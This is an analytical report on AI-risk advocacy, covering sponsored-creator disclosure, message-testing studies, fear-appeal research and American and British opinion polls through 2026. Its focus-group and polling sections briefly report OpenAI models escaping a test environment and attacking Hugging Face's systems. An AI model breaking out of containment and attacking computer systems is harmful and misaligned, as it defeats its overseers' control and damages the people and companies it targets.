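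The group had already written the script, which specified the papers to cite, the warnings to repeat and how frightened she should look. She could change very little of it. Hossenfelder said that people were paying for optimism about AI in the same way, and that most such deals never become public.

If this account is accurate, the offer was worse than anything Lorenz described, because Build American AI gave creators a briefing document with its name on it. But the evidence is weak. Huxiu doesn't identify the group or say how much it offered, and it argues throughout the article that money drives public feeling about AI. One offer also can't show that most warnings are scripted. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both acknowledge working with creators, but the account doesn't connect either of them to the offer.

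### One rule for both sides

A fair rule would let viewers learn from the post itself that somebody paid for it, who paid, who funds the payer if its name reveals little, and whether the payer supplied the words. The size of the fee matters less. The rule would apply whether or not the message is true, so nobody would have to settle the argument about AI first.

| Campaign | What the audience could learn about the payer | What the payer wanted |
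|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's collaborations | ControlAI publishes a list of videos | Videos about the risks of AI |
| Frame Fellowship | The fellowship is public, but supports a creator, not one video | 60% of posts on AI's impact on society |
| Build American AI | In two known posts, the word "ad" and no sponsor's name | Talking points about China, with sample wording |
| Urban Legend's campaigns | Usually nothing | Clicks on a link |
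| Google and Microsoft | Usually which product is for sale | Demonstrations of the product |
| The offer to Hossenfelder | Nothing, since even she could not learn who funded it | A finished script |

By this standard, the best-documented failures are on the industry's side. But they were documented mostly by the industry's critics, and nobody seems to have put as much effort into searching the warning side's videos for tracking links. ControlAI deserves credit for its public list, but the list is more useful to reporters than to viewers, who need to hear the sponsor's name in the first minute and won't go looking for it elsewhere.

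Fellowships and grants are harder to label. A creator who has promised 60% of her posts to one subject may not regard any single post as sponsored, and a "paid partnership" label doesn't quite fit. Her followers would still want to know why she suddenly talks about AI so much. She could explain by naming the funder in her profile for the length of the fellowship.

The names "Build American AI" and "Protect What's Human" don't show who is behind them, which is why the list includes its third item. Build American AI can be traced to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Donors on the warning side can also have a stake. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest, were early investors in Anthropic, and the industry's super PACs argue that the rules the safety movement wants would favour that company. A strict ban on superintelligence would presumably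 cost Anthropic a great deal, so it isn't obvious whether these donors stand to gain or lose. Viewers of a video they paid for should be able to weigh that interest for themselves.

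## Tests of which messages about AI persuade

Researchers have tested messages about AI risk in at least three ways. They have asked people to rank messages, measured whether an argument changes people's estimates of the risk, and watched focus groups react to a script. A message that does well in one of these tests can do badly in another.

### Jobs first, extinction last

For their October 2025 MaxDiff test, Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a European think tank, wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

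Messages about jobs did best. The three messages about children also did well and scored about the same, so campaigners may find it hard to write a bad one on that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as least compelling, and those about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but in their breakdown it came second from last in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also very few to judge a theme by. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one line, in which the speaker says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was about zero.

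To see what MaxDiff scores mean, suppose 100 people all see the same four messages, and each picks the most and least compelling.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

Each message's score is how often people picked it as best minus how often they picked it as worst. The scores always add up to zero, because everyone who picks a best message also has to pick a worst. Unless all four messages tie, at least one must score below zero, even if they are all excellent.

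Suppose researchers show each message to a separate group of 100 people and then offer them a petition. Ten in 100 would sign without reading anything. Forty sign after reading the jobs message, 38 after the children message, 33 after the weapons message and 30 after the extinction message. The extinction message triples the number of signatures, but its MaxDiff score is still −40. The MaxDiff scores could have been the same if all four messages had left the number at ten. Analysts usually fit a statistical model instead of subtracting, but those scores are relative too.

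This kind of ranking can help a campaign that can afford only one advertisement choose between jobs and extinction as its subject. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed a group that read no message to show that.

A randomised trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports the scores as 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

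Jobs may have ranked first in America partly because Seismic's six themes did not include environmental harm, which might have ranked higher. Extinction came last in both countries and with two different methods, so its low rank is hard to attribute to MaxDiff alone. The lab's index seems to compare harms with each other, with the top one set at 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't show whether reading about it made people more willing to act than reading nothing. The lab was not neutral, since its funding appeal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that campaigners could use immediately. But it registered its plan in advance and had no obvious reason to prefer one harm to another.

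The essay also compares support for two real campaigns. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Attending a march takes much longer than signing a petition, so these numbers are weak evidence of which cause is more popular.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. The 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit hardly affected searches for "AI regulation". Those searches rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The coverage mentioned regulation from early on, so some people may have searched for the phrase because they had just read it. The researchers consider search data too volatile to predict lasting mobilisation.

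### One argument and 500 readers

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, describes four polls of the American public from 2024. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main poll. They estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of 11 arguments, rated it, and then estimated the likelihood again. One argument was a decoy, which AI Impacts introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production.

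People started with surprisingly high estimates, averaging 24% with a median of 11%. In the main poll, the genuine arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. Across all the arguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. Among 500 people, that is about 100 who raised it and 75 who lowered it. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap that large would occur about one time in 15. So the poll is weak evidence that one short argument changes people's estimates. At Harvard, the average rose by about six points, but that audience had chosen to attend and listened for an hour.

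People rated the decoy about music the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, but it ranked third from last at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. MaxDiff has the same problem, since it also relies on people's judgement of what is compelling.

The first, smaller poll had printed counterarguments under each argument. In that version, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and the average went up. This should worry campaigners, because outside a survey somebody usually objects. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. Soares could reply at Harvard, and estimates there still rose.

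The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. A commenter on the post offered a good explanation. The text gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate of the probability of extinction, but most participants had started with a higher estimate. Someone who has just answered 20% may find the experts' 5% reassuring.

The ranking of the arguments is shaky, however. If AI Impacts spread the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument, and at the overall rates nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them, so two or three people could change the ranking. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and didn't check the data carefully. In this poll, the arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, such as through dangerous tools or change that comes too fast. Arguments about hostile or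 superior machines came next.

The way researchers ask a question can affect the results more than what people read. AI Impacts got lower starting estimates from people who chose between buttons than from people who typed a number, perhaps because a button marked "less than 1%" made a low answer seem normal. In a pilot experiment that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79% of participants reported more concern about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. In the AI Impacts study, 20% raised their estimates, but that figure came from comparing two separate answers, and many people gave the same number twice. Wilson's participants reported the change themselves, and it is easy to tell a researcher that his material worked.

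### What a real incident added

Engagious, an American research firm, held its dial tests on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its script began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophes and ended with six things the government could do.

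The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident in which OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most people in the August groups had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they stopped regarding the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

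Engagious does not give the number of participants, the dial scores or the name of a client. Focus groups usually have about ten members, so each round probably had roughly 40 people. Its main conclusion, that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", reads like advice to a campaign for such guardrails. Engagious also changed other lines between the rounds, and any of these changes could have helped. The August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which people who use AI had disliked, with one that AI is dehumanising.

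The explanation is still plausible. To accept a warning from Altman, listeners have to trust a man who sells the product, whereas anyone can understand a break-in. AI Impacts' readers were not impressed by authority either, but those authorities were researchers, and the quoted number may have been the problem.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested the messages in Seismic's ranking nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, when writers had no comparable event to base an extinction message on. Existential risk might well rank higher if they repeated the test with a message about models that broke out and hacked a company. But that message would still be about hacking, and people can believe all of it without expecting AI to kill anybody.

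Some of the participants' support didn't depend on catastrophe at all. In July, people backed all six policies whether or not they feared future AI:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies build a "kill switch" for emergencies.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing.
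- Residents get more say over data centres.

Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation", which made them think of bureaucrats. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the measures competently. A campaign for testing and incident reports may therefore not need to mention extinction, but a campaign for a ban on superintelligence does. Engagious did not test a ban.

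It did test a pro-AI script that promised benefits for health, food and the economy, but people in the focus groups believed little of it. The industry would presumably write a better one. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that 32% of American voters agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created, while 31% disagreed. Optimism about AI evidently has more appeal than the focus groups suggested.

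### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly. The first is that they remind people of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. The researchers think a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets off this defence, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this for AI. The other two reasons are that people underestimate exponential growth, so rapidly self-improving AI seems unrealistic to them, and that they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives.

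The most thorough review of frightening messages, however, found that they generally work. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations more than a milder message or none. This puts the typical person who received the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, where no effect would mean 50%. The researchers found very few conditions in which fear appeals failed, and none in which they backfired.

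The message had about twice the effect when it also told people what they could do (0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 without that information). The communication researcher Kim Witte had proposed an explanation in 1992. In her account, a frightened person first judges how serious the threat is, then whether any response would work and whether they could manage it. If they believe both, they act on the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear by changing the subject or deciding that the speaker exaggerates.

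Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok applied a stricter test in 2013, using only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. A greater threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations, but only when efficacy was high. Few experiments met these conditions, so the figure is uncertain. Peters and his colleagues are much more sceptical of fear appeals than Tannenbaum's group, but both reviews support giving people a step they can take.

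In a newer experiment on climate change, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information about the climate increased sharing of a post the most, by 12.1%. But neither it nor any of the other 10 interventions got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for real trees.

The evidence for terror management theory is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. In its classic experiments, people who wrote about their own death tended to judge, say, an essay criticising their country more harshly than people who wrote about something else. That reaction is quite different from ignoring a warning about a technology. A replication project called Many Labs 4 repeated one of these experiments in more than a dozen laboratories and reported in 2022 that it had found no sign of the effect. Even psychologists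 who apply the theory to health think that conscious thoughts of death can lead people to see a doctor as well as to deny the danger.

Public opinion about AI doesn't fit the theory very well either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. People who tell a pollster that extinction is likely have hardly shut out the thought. They may not mean it very seriously, or they may think nothing can be done about it. Fear of death also doesn't easily explain the results from the Engagious groups. The August script was at least as frightening as the July one, but it worked better because the danger had become believable.

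Disbelief and helplessness therefore explain extinction's low rank at least as well as fear of death does. Campaigners should avoid mentioning death if fear of it is the obstacle, give an example if people don't believe the danger, and suggest a specific action if people feel helpless. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could write four versions of a message, about extinction or jobs and with or without a specific action, and show each to a random group along with a real petition. A fifth group would read no message. If the extinction message did badly only when it lacked an action, helplessness would be the better explanation.

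The research on fear appeals may not carry over fully to AI. Most of it concerns health and safety, where people can often act for themselves, as when a smoker quits. No single reader can stop a company from building superintelligence, and a petition is a much less convincing remedy than a vaccination. It is therefore probably harder to persuade people that they can do something effective about AI, and the average effect of 0.29 is more likely to be too high than too low for a campaign about extinction.

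### Anger and something to do

Social Change Lab had expected anger to matter. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement. In its trial the following year, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the lab could not assign emotions at random, so making people angry would not necessarily make them act. Someone who already resents technology companies may be both angrier after reading about data centres and more willing to sign a petition.

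Anger has a practical advantage over dread because angry people have someone to blame, who can usually do something about the problem. Residents can demand that a council reject a data centre. Joseph Gordon-Levitt could ask viewers to vote against politicians who took Meta's money. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on survey experiments, focus groups and interviews. It recommends avoiding stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI differently.

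Extinction is harder to campaign on because it has no victims yet, and several companies and governments share the blame. The founder who wrote the essay on first sentences also warns against stirring up outrage, because anger "can lead to the indefensible". After the attack on Sam Altman's home, campaigners can't treat that risk as remote. Including a legal step that people can take today makes a message more effective, and it may also be the best safeguard against someone choosing an illegal one.

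### Is it honest to start with jobs or children?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms people already recognise and use the resulting pressure to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. A child's suicide might lead legislators to require testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would apply to more dangerous systems too. They compare this to how worries about dirty air, endangered species and energy supplies merged into a single environmental cause. Their example is Molly Russell, a British girl who died after seeing harmful posts on Instagram. Her death helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the kind of posts she saw.

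The plan could easily fail. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that legislators may stop at parental controls or age limits, which would calm the public without making advanced AI any safer, and that companies may dismiss it as a moral panic. It is also unclear whether people who start out worrying about chatbots come to worry about superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi tested only the reverse, whether attention to extinction affects concern about present harms.

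Opening with harm to children is not in itself dishonest, since a group that fears extinction can sincerely care about children as well. But if a mother signs a petition about chatbots and suicide, and the organisers present her signature to Congress as support for a ban on superintelligence, they have misled both her and Congress. If they use it to support a law on testing chatbots before release, they are using it for the purpose she intended, even if they had an additional reason for wanting the law.

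The difficult cases are those where a measure serves one aim but not the other. A bill might ban romantic chatbots for children and do nothing about superintelligence. If organisers lose interest in that bill, or hold it up to get something bigger, they were only using the mother's cause. The essay is unusually frank about the temptation: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." People fighting a data centre because of their water bills might resent being seen as strategically useful.

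Engagious' script avoids most of this problem because the audience hears about jobs, then the escaped models, and then the threat to humanity in one sitting, rather than discovering the last part later. A campaign that works this way also has less to fear from opponents such as David Sacks, who already tell the public that a few rich donors are behind its worries about AI. If the campaign's petition about children mentions superintelligence on the same page, opponents can't expose superintelligence as a hidden concern.

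Being open about extinction risk may still reduce the number of people who sign a petition. A campaign could measure the effect by adding one sentence about extinction to a random half of its petitions about chatbots and children, then comparing how many people sign each version.

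## Whether national opinion changed, and why

Message tests measure how people react when a researcher shows them a campaign's message, while national polls also include people who ignored it. By late 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, and a few pollsters had asked the same question often enough to show when the worry grew. The timing rules out some explanations for the increase but isn't enough to identify a single one.

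### American opinion in late 2026

The Associated Press and NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast".

In the same month, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of people misusing AI, so groups that warn about losing control of AI can't count them all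 as supporters.

Measured support for a pause depends on which other answers a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people who chose "slow down" would probably say yes to a yes-or-no question about a pause, so a campaign could truthfully report a much higher figure.

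*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. It leaves out polls of people who sign up to answer questions online, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel. The share of people with positive views of AI varied a lot across the five surveys. It was 34% when Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 9% when Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, which 37% chose.

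### What the wording does

Small changes of wording matter even more in questions about extinction. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 73% were concerned that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, while 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. In the poll of voters that The Argument published, about a quarter thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. These answers need not conflict, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be concerned and would still call it unlikely.

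British figures vary in the same way. In December 2025, 75% of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. But when YouGov asked Britons in 2023 about the top threats to human survival, AI came well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

Questions about the pace of AI are less sensitive to wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly in February, even though people could say they were not sure and 16% did. The AP-NORC poll found 64% seven months later. But YouGov (2026) got 71% in early May and several points less on a similar question three weeks later.

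### Questions repeated in the same words

Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The table lists the results, from *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), alongside the main campaigns and news stories.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Events since the previous survey |
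|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Release of ChatGPT, two weeks earlier |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, one-sentence statement on extinction |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Bletchley Park summit |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | ControlAI's tool for writing to legislators |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | News of Adam Raine's death, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, superintelligence statement, *The AI Doc*, attack on Sam Altman's home |

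Pew's 2021 survey used a slightly different wording, "artificial intelligence computer programs", but this hardly matters because the answers changed so little the following year. Nearly all the change in opinion came in the first eight months of 2023, when concern rose by 14 percentage points. The three big warnings were published in those months, which was also when most Americans first encountered ChatGPT. The book, the celebrities' statement and the documentary all appeared between the last two surveys. Concern rose by two points in that period, which could easily be due to chance.

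Opinion changed more among young people than in the country as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that young people have also become less excited. If they became more worried while the national figure barely moved, older people must have changed little or become slightly calmer.

Other pollsters found a second shift between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The other Quinnipiac figures below come from GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's published trends (2026).

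| Quinnipiac question | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| AI may make my own job obsolete | 21% | 30% |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

Two more series moved in the same direction. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. The earlier improvement suggests that some of the alarm of 2023 had worn off. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The share expecting AI to have positive effects on society fell from 32% in August 2025 (YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) to 26% in January 2026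 (YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026). It is unclear why Pew's question did not show this shift. Some people whose views changed may have chosen its middle answer, but Gallup offers a middle answer too.

*The AI Doc* can't have caused the rise that Quinnipiac measured, because the interviews ended on 23 March 2026 and the film reached cinemas four days later. The models' escapes and Jacob Coxon's resignation came later still. When Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life in September, 53% expected more harm than good, almost the same as in March, so a summer of alarming AI news did not make people gloomier about what AI would do in their own lives.

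Concern about catastrophe, by contrast, may have risen. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an increase in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar rise in Britain in the week of the warnings. A rise measured within days of a big story may fade, as public attention to nuclear war did after *The Day After*.

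In a January poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. Campaigns that ask people to demand regulation need them to believe it would work.

### A gap between liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the longest comparison over time of concern about extinction itself. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

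Politics probably explains why only one group's opinion changed, since news about AI was available to both. Donald Trump opposed slowing AI development, and his allies included some of the richest investors in AI, which gave liberals a new reason to distrust the industry and conservatives a reason to defend it. The Future of Life Institute recruited Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to prevent this kind of split. In YouGov's figures, conservatives' concern did not rise above its 2023 level, though it might have fallen without the two men.

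### Worry without priority

AI seems to rank low when people have to choose between problems, as it did in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the warnings of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit. Search counts are a rough measure, since people who have just read about a subject may feel no need to look it up, but here they are consistent with the survey.

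In a more recent poll, by The Argument, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. But the interviews took place in May and June 2026, before the summer's escapes, so AI may have moved up since then.

Most autumn polls don't show how people ranked AI against other issues, because they asked people only to rate AI policies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the environment and economic growth, but respondents didn't have to choose between these goals.

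The same problem affects polls about the midterm elections. In states with competitive Senate races, 81% of voters preferred "guardrails" on AI and 6% wanted no regulation, according to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *New Polling*. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its figures measure how many people agree with them, not how many would change their vote. Anyone who did want to vote on AI had little basis for choosing a party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Data centres were an issue in several major races, but a voter angry about an electricity bill is not necessarily voting on AI risk. To find out whether AI risk affected votes, pollsters would have to ask people who had just voted to rank it against prices, health care and other issues.

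Alarm about climate change has similarly not produced a surge of support for Europe's green parties, according to a commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum post about AI polling. The commenter pointed to a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity.

Priorities can also change abruptly. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, recalled that ending the constitutional right to abortion was always unpopular, but polls gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the AI poll with him, worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

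### Rival explanations

Fear for jobs fits the timing of the second shift best. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points, more than the share expecting harm in general did. In Britain, Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found 54% of adults worried about employment, 13 points more than a year earlier. But these trends don't show whether fear for jobs came before or after people turned against AI. Someone who turns against AI for another reason may then expect job losses too.

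Data centres gave people a local grievance that they could hold without having heard of superintelligence. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, and 72% cited electricity costs, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%). Support for a local data centre fell from 37% to 12% if it would add $50 to monthly energy bills.

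The hacks and escapes of summer 2026 came too late to explain either shift, though they may have contributed to September's worry. Statements by AI executives are harder to separate from campaigns, because the executives signed the most famous warning. Executives are also poor messengers, since 74% of adults told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust could still help campaigners. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 survey that people who trusted AI companies less were more willing to support slowing or banning advanced AI.

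Expectations of harm from AI rose over much the same period as people's own use of it. Daily use in private life rose from 14% to 21% of adults between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). If familiarity makes people comfortable, this should have lowered expectations of harm. Either using AI doesn't reassure people much, or something else worried them more than using it reassured them.

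The best evidence that campaigns changed national opinion comes from 2023. After the Center for AI Safety's statement, YouGov found that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by 10 points in a year. The signatories had warned of this threat, but ChatGPT had also been released during that year and may have contributed to the rise. The share who expected a human extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. So the warnings may have led more people to see AI as a possible cause of extinction without making them think extinction was more likely in their lifetime.

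The case is weaker for the second shift. The book and the superintelligence statement came out during it, but opinion moved most on questions about jobs and daily life, which were not the main subject of either. Campaigns about jobs and children could have contributed, but they took up worries people already had.

### Countries that share the same media

If films and viral warnings were the main cause of national opinion about AI, countries that share them should have similar opinions. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry.

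Most people in those six countries can follow the same YouTube channels and English-language news as Americans, so their high level of worry fits a media effect. But all six are rich Western countries, and something else they have in common could explain the worry. Their people's feelings about AI were still positive on balance, so access to the same warnings was not enough to produce the same opinion as in the United States. The United States also has the fiercest fights over data centres, a president who sides with the industry, and much of the campaigners' advertising.

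Egypt and Palestine suggest that AI news does not explain all differences in opinion about AI. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress may answer questions about technology in that mood. He could not say whether using AI makes people trust it or trusting it makes them use it.

### How to isolate one campaign

Surveying the whole country before and after a campaign is not enough to show whether the campaign changed opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) gives answers to the same questions from February and March and from June and July, before and after *The AI Doc* ran in cinemas. But so few people bought tickets that the 1,320 people in the second survey probably included at most one who had seen the film in a cinema.

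A campaign could learn much more by advertising in some regions before others, in random order. Suppose it runs television advertisements in 50 randomly chosen regions in September and in 50 others in November. In August, 40% of people in each group are worried about AI. By late October, the figure is 47% in the first group and 45% in the second. Comparing only the first group's August and October figures would suggest that the campaign added seven points, but the advertisements added two and other events that autumn added five. A resignation like Coxon's would affect both groups at once, so its effect would mostly cancel out when they were compared.

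Detecting an effect of two percentage points would take nearly 10,000 interviews in each group, and more in practice because people in the same region resemble each other. Counting actions may be cheaper. ControlAI's tool directs messages to particular legislators, and Team Human asks signatories for a postal code, so both campaigns could compare how many people acted in each region without interviewing anyone, though they would learn less about the opinions of people who didn't act.

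Online campaigns are harder to limit to particular areas. A video by Mark Rober reaches every region on the same day, though its sponsor could still pay to promote it in randomly chosen areas. Some people elsewhere would see it anyway, so comparing the areas would understate the campaign's effect. National events such as the pause letter can't be introduced in one area at a time, so the best substitute is a survey that interviews a fresh random sample every day. Such a survey could have shown whether worry jumped when Coxon posted on 8 September or had been rising since July.
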